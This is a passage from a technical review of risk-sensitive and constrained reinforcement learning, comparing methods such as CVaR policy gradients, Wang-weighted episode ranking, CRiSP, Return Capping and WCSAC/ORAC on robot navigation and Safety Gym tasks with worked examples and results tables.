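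*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) reports a success rate of 97.76% for a robot moving among 20 people. The robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 20 for a collision. A separate safety cost is highest for a collision and lower for a near miss. During training, the algorithm calculates the mean safety cost of the worst 5% of recent episodes and raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour when that mean exceeds a limit.

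In familiar crowds this robot was barely safer than GenSafeNav, an earlier system that also limits a safety cost and succeeded 97.28% of the time. The difference was larger when pedestrians moved in ways the robots hadn't trained for. To isolate the effect of CVaR, Li and colleagues point to a version of their robot that predicts people's movements the same way GenSafeNav does. That version succeeded more often than GenSafeNav by 1.68, 3.28 and 4.72 percentage points in three kinds of unfamiliar crowd. The smallest gain is about as large as the variation between random seeds. Even the full system collided in 13% to 24% of those tests.

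CVaR therefore helped modestly here, although it produced the least successful robot in Markowitz and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues applied it to a cost that counts collisions while the robot still maximised average reward, whereas Markowitz and colleagues applied it to a return with no collision penalty.

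## Giving bad episodes more weight in Safety Gym

The crowd experiment retrained only the last layer of a finished network. In its follow-up, *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch and left out loss aversion in most of their runs. Their method ranks the episodes in each training batch by return and gives the worst ones more influence on the policy. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way had lower safety costs and earned more reward than standard agents.

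### Ranking a batch

An ordinary policy gradient gives every episode the same weight. Markowitz and colleagues sort the N episodes in a batch from worst to best and multiply the contribution of the i-th worst by

w′(i/N) + w′((i − 1)/N)

Here w′ is the slope of a weighting curve w. They then rescale the weights within each batch. Their main curve is one that Wang proposed in 2000 for pricing insurance and financial risks:

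w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. At η = 0 the weighting curve is a straight line and all episodes count equally. A positive η, which the researchers call pessimistic, gives more weight to the worst episodes, and a negative η gives more weight to the best ones.

When η is positive, the slope of w at p = 0 is infinite, so the formula fails for the worst episode. It is easier by hand to weight the i-th worst episode by the rise in w over its share of the ranking, w(i/N) − w((i − 1)/N), which gives nearly the same weights for the other episodes. In a batch of five, the worst episode covers the range from 0 to 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, adding η = 0.5 gives −0.34, and Φ(−0.34) is 0.366, so the worst episode has 36.6% of the weight instead of 20%.

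The table applies these weights to five invented returns with an average of 8. The push is the episode's return minus that average, multiplied by the weight. A negative push makes the episode's actions less likely.

| Return | Distance from average | Equal weight | Push | Weight at η = 0.5 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −12 | 0.200 | −2.40 | 0.366 | −4.40 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.200 | −0.40 | 0.231 | −0.46 |
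| 10 | +2 | 0.200 | +0.40 | 0.177 | +0.35 |
| 12 | +4 | 0.200 | +0.80 | 0.136 | +0.54 |
| 16 | +8 | 0.200 | +1.60 | 0.090 | +0.72 |

With equal weights, the positive and negative pushes each total 2.8. With pessimistic weights, the negative pushes total about 4.9 and the positive ones 1.6, so the agent mostly learns what to stop doing.

The method needs neither λ nor a reference point, because an episode's weight depends only on its rank. If every return in the batch rose by 10, the weights would stay the same. But ranking also limits the extra weight a disaster can get. Markowitz and colleagues used batches of 30 episodes, in which the worst one gets about 9.1% of the weight at η = 0.5, or 2.7 times an equal share. A disaster that happens once in a thousand episodes appears in only 3% of batches, and it gets no more weight there than a mildly disappointing episode that comes last in another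 batch.

The full algorithm also scores each step by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the step turned out than a critic network predicted. It multiplies the advantage of every step by the episode's weight. A step that went better than predicted is therefore reinforced more strongly in a bad episode than in a good one, and a step that went worse is also discouraged more strongly.

The derivation of this rule has a gap. Markowitz and colleagues drop the terms that combine one episode's return with another's actions, because such terms average zero when the episodes are independent. But they do this after sorting the episodes, and an episode's rank depends on its actions, so these terms may not average zero. Suppose a policy earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. At η = 0.5, the true slope of the objective with respect to the probability of earning 1 is 0.88. In large batches the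 simplified rule gives 0.62, or 1.00 after subtracting the average return, which should make no difference on average. All three slopes have the same sign, but in a harder problem the rule may not converge to the policy that maximises Wang's formula. (Lepel and Barakat's gradient doesn't have this problem.) The experiments therefore test a way of reweighting episodes more than a precise attitude to risk.

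### Six tasks with fixed penalties

Safety Gym is a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. Markowitz and colleagues used two robots, Point and Car, on three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of positions. They chose the level with the most obstacles, which include hazardous areas, pillars, vases, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The simulator places the goals and obstacles at random in each episode, so even a fixed policy has good and bad episodes.

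The simulator records a safety cost of 1 for any step with an adverse event but doesn't subtract it from the reward. Markowitz and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty for each such step: 0.075 in the Goal tasks, 0.05 in the Button tasks and 0.025 in the Push tasks. In a Button task, a robot that spends 100 steps in contact with obstacles therefore loses 5 points of reward. An episode can rank near the bottom because the robot hit things or because it made little progress.

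The researchers trained five agents from different random seeds for each objective, the minimum that *SoK* recommends. The first comparison covered four objectives: expected reward, standard CPT with λ = 2.25, and Wang's curve at η = 0.5 and at η = −0.5. They then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average return, with the average under the pessimistic weights in brackets. Both averages include the penalties.

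| Training objective | PointGoal2 | CarButton2 | PointPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 15.6 (12.4) | 11.5 (6.4) | 4.1 (2.0) |
| Standard CPT | 15.2 (12.1) | 11.8 (7.1) | 3.9 (2.2) |
| Optimistic, η = −0.5 | 11.0 (7.8) | 8.7 (2.8) | 3.2 (1.0) |
| Pessimistic, η = 0.5 | 17.9 (15.3) | 16.7 (12.2) | 9.3 (6.6) |

The pessimistic agents did best on both measures in all three tasks. Their average safety costs were also lower in both training and testing, though the paper shows costs only as graphs.

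The human formula made almost no difference. The CPT agents' average returns were within 0.4 of the expected-reward agents', much less than the variation between seeds, so loss aversion wasn't what helped the pessimistic agents. The appendix gives the exponent as 0.61 for losses and 0.69 for gains, the reverse of Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. It lists a reference point of 10, but the CPT scores in PointPush2 were positive for agents that averaged about 4, so the reference point there was probably lower.

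The pessimistic agents' rewards rose across nearly the whole distribution, so they did not mainly trade average reward for better bad episodes. In PointGoal2, they gained 2.3 points on the average and 2.9 on the pessimistic average. In CarButton2, they gained 5.2 and 5.8, and in PointPush2 the average rose more than the pessimistic average did. The optimistic agents scored lower than the pessimistic agents even on the measure they had trained for, with 14.0 against 20.2 in PointGoal2.

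As with the robot in the crowd, an agent trained to maximize expected reward hasn't finished learning if a risk-sensitive agent achieves a higher expected reward. The evidence for this is stronger in Safety Gym, because the gaps appear in several tasks and exceed the variation between seeds.

### How much of the lead comes from the weighting

Markowitz and colleagues also compared the pessimistic agents with PPO and with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older method that limits how far each update can change the policy. At η = 0.5, the pessimistic agents had higher total reward and lower cost than both methods in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, they needed a milder setting of η = 0.25, which gives the worst of five episodes about 28% of the weight. The researchers suggest starting at 0.5 and reducing η if necessary.

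The comparison with PPO exaggerates the effect of the weighting, because the pessimistic agents also used a different update. PPO reuses each batch for several small updates and restricts how far an action's probability can move from its old value. Markowitz and colleagues kept the restriction but applied it to the logarithm of the probability. After the first update on a batch, this multiplies PPO's push on an action by the action's old probability divided by its new one. For example, the next push is 9% smaller than PPO's for a good action whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, and 11% larger for a bad action whose probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45.

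This small asymmetry helps even when all episodes count equally. Markowitz and Staley (2023), in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, tested the unweighted update on the same six tasks with the same penalties. It beat PPO on all of them and was about as good as TRPO or slightly better. The comparison of the four objectives is therefore the better test of the weighting, because its expected-reward agents already used the new update.

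The comparison still doesn't include a larger penalty. The researchers chose one penalty for each type of task and used it for both robots, which may be too crude. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 30 in PointGoal but only 10 in CarGoal. That paper's researchers then picked the weight with the fewest violations from those that didn't clearly reduce the return. An expected-reward agent with a penalty chosen this way would be a fairer comparison on safety.

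The pessimistic agents had fewer collisions and scored higher under the original penalty. A larger penalty would be expected to reduce collisions, but it couldn't raise a fully trained agent's score under the original, smaller penalty, so the weighting must also have made training more effective.

### Why pessimism might help an agent learn

Markowitz and colleagues' first explanation is exploration. Each agent draws its controls at random from a bell curve, with a mean that depends on what the robot observes and a standard deviation σ that the agent learns separately. During training, σ normally shrinks and the agent tries fewer new things. If σ shrinks too soon, the agent can get stuck with a mediocre policy.

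A single step changes σ in proportion to

(1/σ) × [ (a − μ)²/σ² − 1 ] × A

where a is the chosen control, μ is the mean and A is the advantage. The bracket is negative whenever the control falls within one standard deviation of the mean, which happens about 68% of the time. For a control half a standard deviation away, it equals −0.75. If the result was good, with A = 2, the product is negative and σ shrinks. If it was bad, with A = −2, the product is positive and σ grows. With equal weights these two steps cancel. If the bad step comes from the worst of the five episodes in the earlier table and the good one from the best, the bad step counts four times as much and σ grows.

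The measurements fit this account, since the pessimistic policies stayed more random during training. Optimistic weighting should have the opposite effect. The extra randomness didn't affect the final test scores, because each agent took its most likely action during testing.

But Markowitz and colleagues also warn that exploration can't be the only cause, because agents trained with First-Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), a method for learning under a cost limit, stayed even more random and earned less reward. They therefore add that a pessimistic agent keeps working on its weak spots. Once it can handle one kind of bad episode, another kind moves to the bottom of the ranking and gets the most weight. An optimistic agent keeps refining what it already does well and neglects the rest.

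Giving bad episodes more weight could plausibly help when the obstacles move from episode to episode, because the worst layouts are often the ones the agent can still learn from. It would help less if the worst episodes were just unlucky. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the effect of exploration. Training a risk-neutral agent with a bonus for random actions would show how much exploration achieves alone, and giving extra weight to a fixed set of difficult layouts would help test whether focusing on them improves learning.

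Pessimism doesn't always help exploration either, as Lepel and Barakat found in their simulated city. The strength of the weighting may matter. In the Safety Gym task PointButton2, Markowitz and colleagues found similar total rewards over a broad range of η around 0.5, with costs falling as η rose. Beyond that range, the agent gave too little weight to its good episodes and the benefits disappeared.

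The researchers also tried η = 0.75 on MT10, a set of ten kinds of robot-arm task, and got much better results than with PPO. The measure was task success, so the gain looks like better learning rather than caution. But Markowitz and Staley also beat PPO by a wide margin on MT10 without weighting episodes, so some of the gain probably came from the new update.

### Adding a cost limit

With a fixed penalty, the designer doesn't know in advance how many collisions the finished policy will have. A cost constraint lets the designer choose the average cost and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty. Markowitz and colleagues call their constrained version CRiSP. After each batch it changes the penalty m according to

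m ← m + α × (average cost − limit)

where α is a small learning rate. With a limit of 25 and an average cost of 40, the penalty rises by 15α. If the cost falls to 20, the penalty drops by 5α. The agent learns from reward minus m times cost, and the algorithm still gives the worst-ranked episodes more weight.

The comparison included FOCOPS and two versions of Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which adjusts its penalty in the same way. One version used PPO's updates and the other used TRPO's. In each task, the researchers set the limit at half the cost of an agent trained without a penalty. CRiSP earned more positive reward than all the other methods at the same cost level in all six tasks.

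Again, part of the improvement comes from the new update. When Markowitz and Staley used it in RCPO without weighting the episodes, it earned more reward than the PPO version at the same cost targets. It also did better than the TRPO version with the Point robot and about as well with the Car.

### Constrained methods since then

Researchers have kept developing methods with a cost limit, and many now test them in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The penalty in these methods still tends to react late. It rises until the cost falls below the limit, but by then it may be too high, and the agent becomes overcautious until the penalty comes down. Markowitz and colleagues saw these oscillations in two standard constrained methods unless the penalty changed very slowly or the cost limit was very low. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats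 this as a control problem and reports smaller oscillations with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also reports better stability and safety, with competitive reward. Both papers' results come from simulation.

Another recent method gives unequal weights to safety costs above and below the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from x, roughly the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and add a multiple of this function to the training loss:

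x if x is zero or positive

α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x is negative

The agent therefore gets a small incentive, never more than α, for staying below the limit, and a penalty that keeps growing above it. At α = 0.5, exceeding the limit by 1 counts 2.3 times as much as staying below it by 1, close to the human λ of 2.25. At a distance of 5 from the limit, the ratio is 10. The cost limit serves as the reference point, and the designer has a clear reason for choosing it. The penalty grows linearly, so its weight per unit doesn't fall for larger violations, whereas in prospect theory it does fall for large losses.

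Hazra and colleagues compared this method with ordinary PPO and eight constrained methods. In Safety Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25, some of the other methods earned more reward but broke the limit. Their own agent, run at α = 0.1, also broke it frequently. In tests with simulated running robots, α = 0.1 brought more reward than α = 0.5 but controlled costs less well and led to more violations. A designer who sets a cost limit therefore still has to do some tuning, and the agent may still exceed the limit.

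Difficult tasks show this more clearly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives results for two algorithms after 3 million training steps, also with a limit of 25:

| Algorithm | PointGoal return | PointGoal cost | CarButton return | CarButton cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS-SAC | 18.1 | 23.3 | −1.6 | 4.0 |
| VT-MPO | 17.7 | 30.3 | 0.8 | 58.8 |

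In PointGoal, AS-SAC earned a good return and kept its cost within the limit of 25, although the uncertainty of about 11 in that cost extends well past the limit. In CarButton, AS-SAC had a very low cost but accomplished nothing, while VT-MPO accomplished almost nothing and still had more than twice the permitted cost.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how much reward an agent loses as its costs fall. The table lists return and then cost at four values of the setting z₀.

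| z₀ | PointGoal2 | PointButton2 | CarGoal2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | 10.0, 20.9 | 10.5, 21.6 | 10.1, 24.4 |
| −15 | 5.9, 7.4 | 6.8, 8.6 | 6.3, 8.3 |
| −5 | 2.9, 3.0 | 3.1, 3.3 | 0.0, 2.5 |
| 0 | 1.1, 2.9 | −1.4, 3.5 | −1.5, 3.7 |

Moving from −25 to −15 cuts the cost by about two thirds but also cuts the return by roughly 35% to 41%. Moving from −5 to 0 reduces the return further without clearly reducing the cost. Neither these results nor those of Hazra and colleagues include CRiSP, so they don't show whether ranking episodes would still help the newer methods.

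### More reward or more safety

Two agents that finish training at the same cost limit have the same average safety cost. By that measure, CRiSP's weighting increased its policies' reward but did not make them safer. CRiSP also tended to learn a lower penalty than every other method except FOCOPS, which suggests that the weighting partly replaced the penalty instead of adding to it. Earning more reward within the limit is still valuable, and *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for constrained agents, is based on the idea that an agent can do so with a more refined strategy.

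A designer could also give up the extra reward for more safety by lowering the cost limit. Between the two loosest settings for PointGoal2 in the last table, each point of return corresponds to about 3.3 units of cost. If CRiSP had a similar trade-off, an advantage of 2 points would let it match a rival's return with a limit about 6 or 7 units lower. This is only a rough illustration, since the two methods may have quite different trade-offs.

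The weighting may also reduce accidents during training. In PointButton2, a larger η brought the cost down to its limit sooner, but too large an η reduced the reward. For a robot that learns in a real building, reaching the limit sooner could matter more than the reward it earns afterwards.

The trained policies might also differ in how their costs are spread across episodes. Suppose one robot has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another has a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both meet an average limit of 25. Setting η = 0.5 puts about 22% of the weight on the worst tenth of episodes. If the robots earn the same positive reward and the ranking includes the penalties, the second robot's cost counts as 54, so the weighting favours the first robot. But CRiSP's published algorithm ranks episodes by their "full-episode rewards", and it is unclear whether these include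 the penalties. If they don't, an episode with 250 collisions could rank near the top as long as the robot reached enough goals. Markowitz and colleagues report only average costs, so their results can't show whether CRiSP made the worst episodes less dangerous.

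## Training on the worst outcomes only

An agent that maximises CVaR at 10% puts all the weight on the worst tenth of episodes, compared with about 22% under Wang's curve at η = 0.5. For CVaR at level α, the weighting curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the worst fraction α of episodes, then stays flat. Each episode in that fraction gets 1/α times its usual weight and the rest get none, which corresponds to an infinite λ in prospect theory.

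Another formula for CVaR shows where the reference point is:

CVaR = the maximum, over y, of [ y − (1/α) × the average of max(y − R, 0) ]

The best y is the α-quantile of the return R, the level that the worst fraction α of episodes falls below. Shortfalls below y count in proportion to their size, so no curvature encourages the agent to take reckless risks when it is behind. The standard CPT agent chose an even chance of losing 105 or nothing over a certain loss of 50. An agent that maximises CVaR at 10% values that gamble at −105, so it accepts the certain loss.

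A policy trained on CVaR at 10% can still risk very rare disasters, because CVaR at that level multiplies their probability by only ten. Suppose the delivery robot falls on one in a thousand trips past the staircase. Falls then make up 1% of the worst tenth of trips, so the stairs score 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88. This is higher than the long route's 10, so the robot takes the stairs route. It would take the long route only if α were below about 5.6%.

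### Eighteen episodes out of twenty

The standard training method, the CVaR policy gradient (CVaR-PG), runs N episodes and finds the α-quantile q of their returns. It then estimates the gradient as

(1/αN) × the sum, over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q, of [ (Rᵢ − q) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Suppose a robot that is still learning runs 20 episodes with α at 10%. The two worst return −100 and −40, the third worst returns 5, and the others return between 8 and 14. With q = 5, the two worst episodes get scores of −105 and −45, and the other 18 get zero. (Some definitions take the second-worst return as q, which leaves a single episode with any influence.)

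The most obvious problem is that most episodes are wasted. If α is 10%, the robot has to run 1,000 episodes to learn from 100 of them, and if α is 5%, it has to run 2,000. The same applies when CVaR limits a safety cost instead of serving as the objective. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size in that case at α times the number of episodes.

Greenberg and colleagues named the other problem blindness to success. If one of the 18 discarded episodes had found a safe route worth 50, the scores would be the same. No score is ever positive, so the agent learns only what to avoid. This may partly explain why the CVaR robot in the crowd reached its goal in only 2.8% of tests. Training can also stop altogether. If three or more of the 20 episodes time out with the same lowest return, q equals that return and every score is zero. The milder pessimistic weights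 in Safety Gym avoid this problem because every episode keeps some influence.

### Capping the good episodes

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the episodes and caps high returns instead. The agent maximises the average of min(R, C), where R is an episode's return and C is the cap. The table shows the scores for the same 20 episodes with a cap of 10, the return of the long route. For Return Capping, the score is the capped return minus the batch average of 1.55.

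| Return | Number of episodes | Score under CVaR-PG | Score under Return Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1 | −105 | −101.55 |
| −40 | 1 | −45 | −41.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | +3.45 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | +6.45 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | +7.45 |
| 10 to 14 | 14 | 0 | +8.45 |

The two bad episodes still influence training the most, but the agent now also learns from the 18 that avoided disaster. It has no reason to prefer 14 to 10, so it won't take risks to get the extra 4.

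Mead and colleagues proved that this objective has the same best policy as CVaR if C is the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy. They split a policy's episodes into the worst fraction α and the rest. Capping can't raise a return, so the worst fraction contributes at most α times the policy's CVaR to the capped average, which is at most α times the best achievable CVaR. The rest contribute at most (1 − α)C, because no capped return exceeds C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits. Any other policy that maximises the capped average must also reach both, so it has the same CVaR.

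Nobody knows that quantile before training, so the algorithm moves C a little towards the current policy's quantile after each update. Early in training, the current policy's quantile may be so low that all capped returns are equal, so the designer also sets a minimum for C. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid minimum, since it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's quantile. For a robot, doing nothing is often a convenient policy to use for this. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) notes that the method requires this externally supplied minimum.

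The agent also needs the running total of its rewards, both as an input and to apply the cap at each step. With a cap of 10 and a total of 8, a reward of 5 counts as 2. If the agent then loses 4, its total falls from 13 to 9, and the loss counts as 1.

### What the capped agents learned

Mead and colleagues tested Return Capping on a betting game, a car choosing between roads, two mazes and a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a spacecraft must land gently. They compared it with ordinary PPO, CVaR-PG and a stronger baseline of their own, CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO's updates to the worst episodes only. They plot most results as learning curves, but the rules of the simpler tasks are enough to work out how much average reward a cautious policy gives up.

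In the betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gains about 252 tokens on average but loses all 16 in 74% of games, so its CVaR at 20% is −16. The policy trained with CVaR-PG bet almost nothing, so its CVaR was near zero. Return Capping beat both CVaR baselines.

In the smaller maze, the short path to the goal takes 6 steps and passes a guard, who adds a random reward with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The safe path takes 14 steps. With 10 points for the goal and −1 per step, the short path averages +4 and has a CVaR at 20% of about −40, while the safe path always returns −4. Taking the safe path therefore lowers the average return by 8 points and improves the CVaR by about 36. Return Capping and CVaR-PPO both learned to take the safe path, but Return Capping needed only about half as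 many training steps.

The larger maze separated the methods more clearly. Mead and colleagues trained each one six times, with α at 5%:

| Method | Runs that learned the safe path | Runs that learned the short path | Runs that never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR-PG | 0 | 0 | 6 |

On the road task, CVaR-PPO did about as well as Return Capping, but only after the researchers excluded two of its eight runs from the main plot because those runs hadn't learned to reach the goal. In Lunar Lander, landing on the right earned a highly random bonus that averaged 70 points. CVaR-PPO learned to land on the left but then stopped improving. Return Capping landed there competently, but only with a minimum cap taken from a fully trained risk-neutral policy, and training that policy took 400,000 extra steps.

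When the researchers set the minimum in the mazes to the theoretically correct value, the agents tended to settle on the short path, which is easier to find. A lower minimum worked better, probably because it initially made the agents indifferent to the length of their route, so they kept exploring long enough to discover the safe path.

In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), Luo and Delage tested Return Capping with ten random seeds on a similar maze, Lunar Lander and a pole-balancing task, with less favourable results. It earned high returns in all three, but some maze runs didn't settle on the safe path, and in the pole-balancing task it didn't consistently avoid the region with noisy rewards. Luo and Delage's own method was the most consistently risk-averse while also earning high returns. It adds a second gradient, which raises individual quantiles of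 the return and learns from every episode. They used smaller batches and a different training setup from Mead and colleagues, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But each team found that its own method performed best, and in most of these tasks the danger is a noisy reward, not a crash that the experimenters counted separately.

### Critics that predict the whole spread

Another way to avoid discarding episodes is to let the critic learn from all of them and apply the pessimism only when the agent chooses an action. A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of an action's return instead of only its average. To learn the 10% quantile, it moves its estimate down nine units when a result is below it and up one unit when a result is above it. These moves balance when 10% of results are below the estimate. This resembles the κ rule, except that a very large surprise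 moves the estimate no further than a fairly large one.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) trains a network that takes any fraction τ between 0 and 1 as an input and outputs the τ-quantile of each action's return. Averaging the outputs over random values of τ from the full range gives the expected return. Drawing τ only from 0 to 0.1 gives CVaR at 10% instead. Other risk attitudes require only a formula that transforms τ before it enters the network.

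Dabney and colleagues tested several such formulas on six Atari games and compared average scores. Two cautious settings, one of them CVaR at 10%, clearly beat the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault, but CVaR scored somewhat lower than that agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did much worse than the risk-neutral one on three games. The researchers suggest that caution may keep the player alive longer, which in many games also brings more points.

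The weighting curve from CPT, with an exponent of 0.71, made almost no difference. This result is weak evidence about human weighting, because the agent applied the curve to τ and not to the weight of each outcome. At τ = 0.01, for example, it used the 3.6% quantile. As a result, the worst 1% of returns got about 0.16% of the weight, where CPT would have given them 3.6%. Dabney and colleagues note that this setting reduces the influence of the tails. The experiment also left out λ and the reference point, so it didn't test loss aversion.

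### Why caution at every step isn't caution overall

Picking the action with the best CVaR at each step does not always give the best CVaR over the whole episode. Suppose an episode starts with a coin flip that gives a reward of 100 or 0. The agent then chooses between a certain 5 and an even chance of 20 or −4, and the designer wants the best CVaR at 50%.

After an unlucky flip, the step-by-step agent compares the certain 5 with the worst half of the gamble, which is −4, and takes the 5. But the worst half of all episodes is the half with the unlucky flip, and whole-episode CVaR is the average return over that half. Taking the 5 therefore gives a whole-episode CVaR of 5, while taking the gamble would give 8, its average.

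As with expectiles, pessimism applied at every step compounds. If two independent steps each have a 10% chance of failure, an agent that applies CVaR at 10% to each step plans as though both will fail, although that happens in only 1% of episodes. Mead and colleagues note that such objectives can also be too optimistic.

Tracking the running total also solves this problem. For a fixed y, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below y, and all it needs for that is the state and the total so far. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this to solve the problem backwards from the last step, and shows that random choices bring no benefit, unlike with the full CPT value. However, the agent gets no feedback until the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes a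 Q-learning method for whole-episode CVaR. On a small grid, the method converged after 50,000 training iterations, and its policies closely matched the exact solution at most values of α.

However, the whole-episode answer isn't necessarily safer. If the −4 in the example stands for a collision, the agent with the better CVaR collides in half of its unlucky episodes, while the step-by-step agent never collides.

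### Limiting the worst costs

A designer can also leave the reward alone and limit the CVaR of a separate safety cost, as Li and colleagues did for their robot in the crowd. An earlier method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), trains a distributional critic on the costs and maximises

predicted reward − λ × (CVaR of the cost − limit)

where λ is a penalty that adjusts during training. All episodes contribute to the reward part, so the agent keeps learning from its successes. It can still become too timid to explore.

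*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. When the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 20. A risk-neutral agent took the short path in every run. WCSAC should have taken the long path, but in 40% of runs it didn't learn to.

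ORAC gathers experience with a bolder policy than the one it is training. It trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. When exploring, it adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward and subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted cost, which draws the agent towards actions it knows little about. It also lowers the penalty when the predicted cost is within the limit. If the penalty λ is 6 and the limit is 10, a predicted cost of 7 reduces the penalty to 3, while a predicted cost of 12 raises it to 8.

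| Chance of a guard | WCSAC runs that learned the long path | ORAC runs that learned the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

These figures come from ten runs per setting. The gain is large, but ORAC doesn't guarantee safety while it explores, and the researchers don't claim it does.

The advantage was much smaller in Safety Gymnasium. McCarthy and colleagues set a cost limit of 10, trained ten agents per method and tested each for 100 episodes. The risk-neutral baseline limited average cost, while the other two methods limited CVaR at 50%.

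| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost | CVaR of cost at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Risk-neutral | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1 | Risk-neutral | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

Limiting CVaR cut the average cost by about two thirds or more and reduced the reward by only 3% to 5%. But the risk-neutral agents exceeded their own limit by more than half, so the comparison partly reflects their failure to meet it. A comparison with an agent that kept its average cost at 5 would show what CVaR adds to a stricter limit. ORAC's lead over WCSAC is mostly within the variation between seeds. When the limit applied to CVaR at 25%, both methods slightly exceeded it in PointButton1 (12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC).

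Caution reduced the reward more in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent keeps a building comfortable through occasional power cuts. The CVaR of the cost at 5% was 861 for the risk-neutral agent and 703 for ORAC, below the limit of 720, but the reward, which penalises demand on the electricity grid, fell from −606 to −1,299. WCSAC reached 700 with a reward of −1,417. During power cuts, the rare event they were supposed to prepare for, both cautious agents kept the temperature within limits more often than the risk-neutral agent but left slightly more of the building's energy demand unmet.

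Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply the risk measure to individual steps instead of whole episodes. An optimized certainty equivalent of a random reward Z is

the maximum, over t, of [ t + the average of g(Z − t) ]

where g is a utility function and t serves as a reference point that the algorithm finds for itself. If g has a slope of 0.5 for gains and 2 for losses, every outcome counts, but a shortfall counts four times as much as an equal gain. CVaR is the extreme case in which gains have a slope of zero. For a fixed t, the formula just changes the reward at each step, so any standard algorithm can train the policy while a second procedure adjusts t and the penalty.

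This avoids a running total, but the agent no longer distinguishes a cost spread over many episodes from the same cost concentrated in a few. Without discounting, a robot with a cost of 25 in every episode gets the same score as one with a cost of 250 in every tenth episode.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with the Point robot on four navigation tasks, using PPO to train the policy. The baseline was PPO with no constraint.

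| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agents had no violations, but they earned 35% less reward than the baseline in Circle, 38% less in Goal and 89% less in Button. In Push they earned more. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes, so the true violation rate could still be as high as about a quarter of episodes.

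The zeros also can't be credited to CVaR specifically, because the researchers set the cost limit at zero, and an ordinary constraint on the average cost with that limit would have required the same behaviour. The cost in these tasks is 0 or 1 at each step. Since it is never negative, its CVaR or its average can be zero only if the cost is always zero.

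## Representing catastrophe in the environment itself

A designer may not need to change the agent's objective, its learning rule or the limits on its behaviour, as the methods described so far do. If a failure ends all future reward and the agent has learned this, maximising expected return already favours caution.

In the original staircase example, the delivery robot fell, lost 100 points and went back to work. Suppose instead that a fall destroys it, and that it discounts each successive delivery by a further factor of 0.99. Always taking the long route is worth 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points. Always taking the stairs is worth 10.88 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 547, because the robot has only a 99% chance of surviving each trip. The risk-neutral robot therefore takes the long route, and would do so even if the fall carried no penalty.

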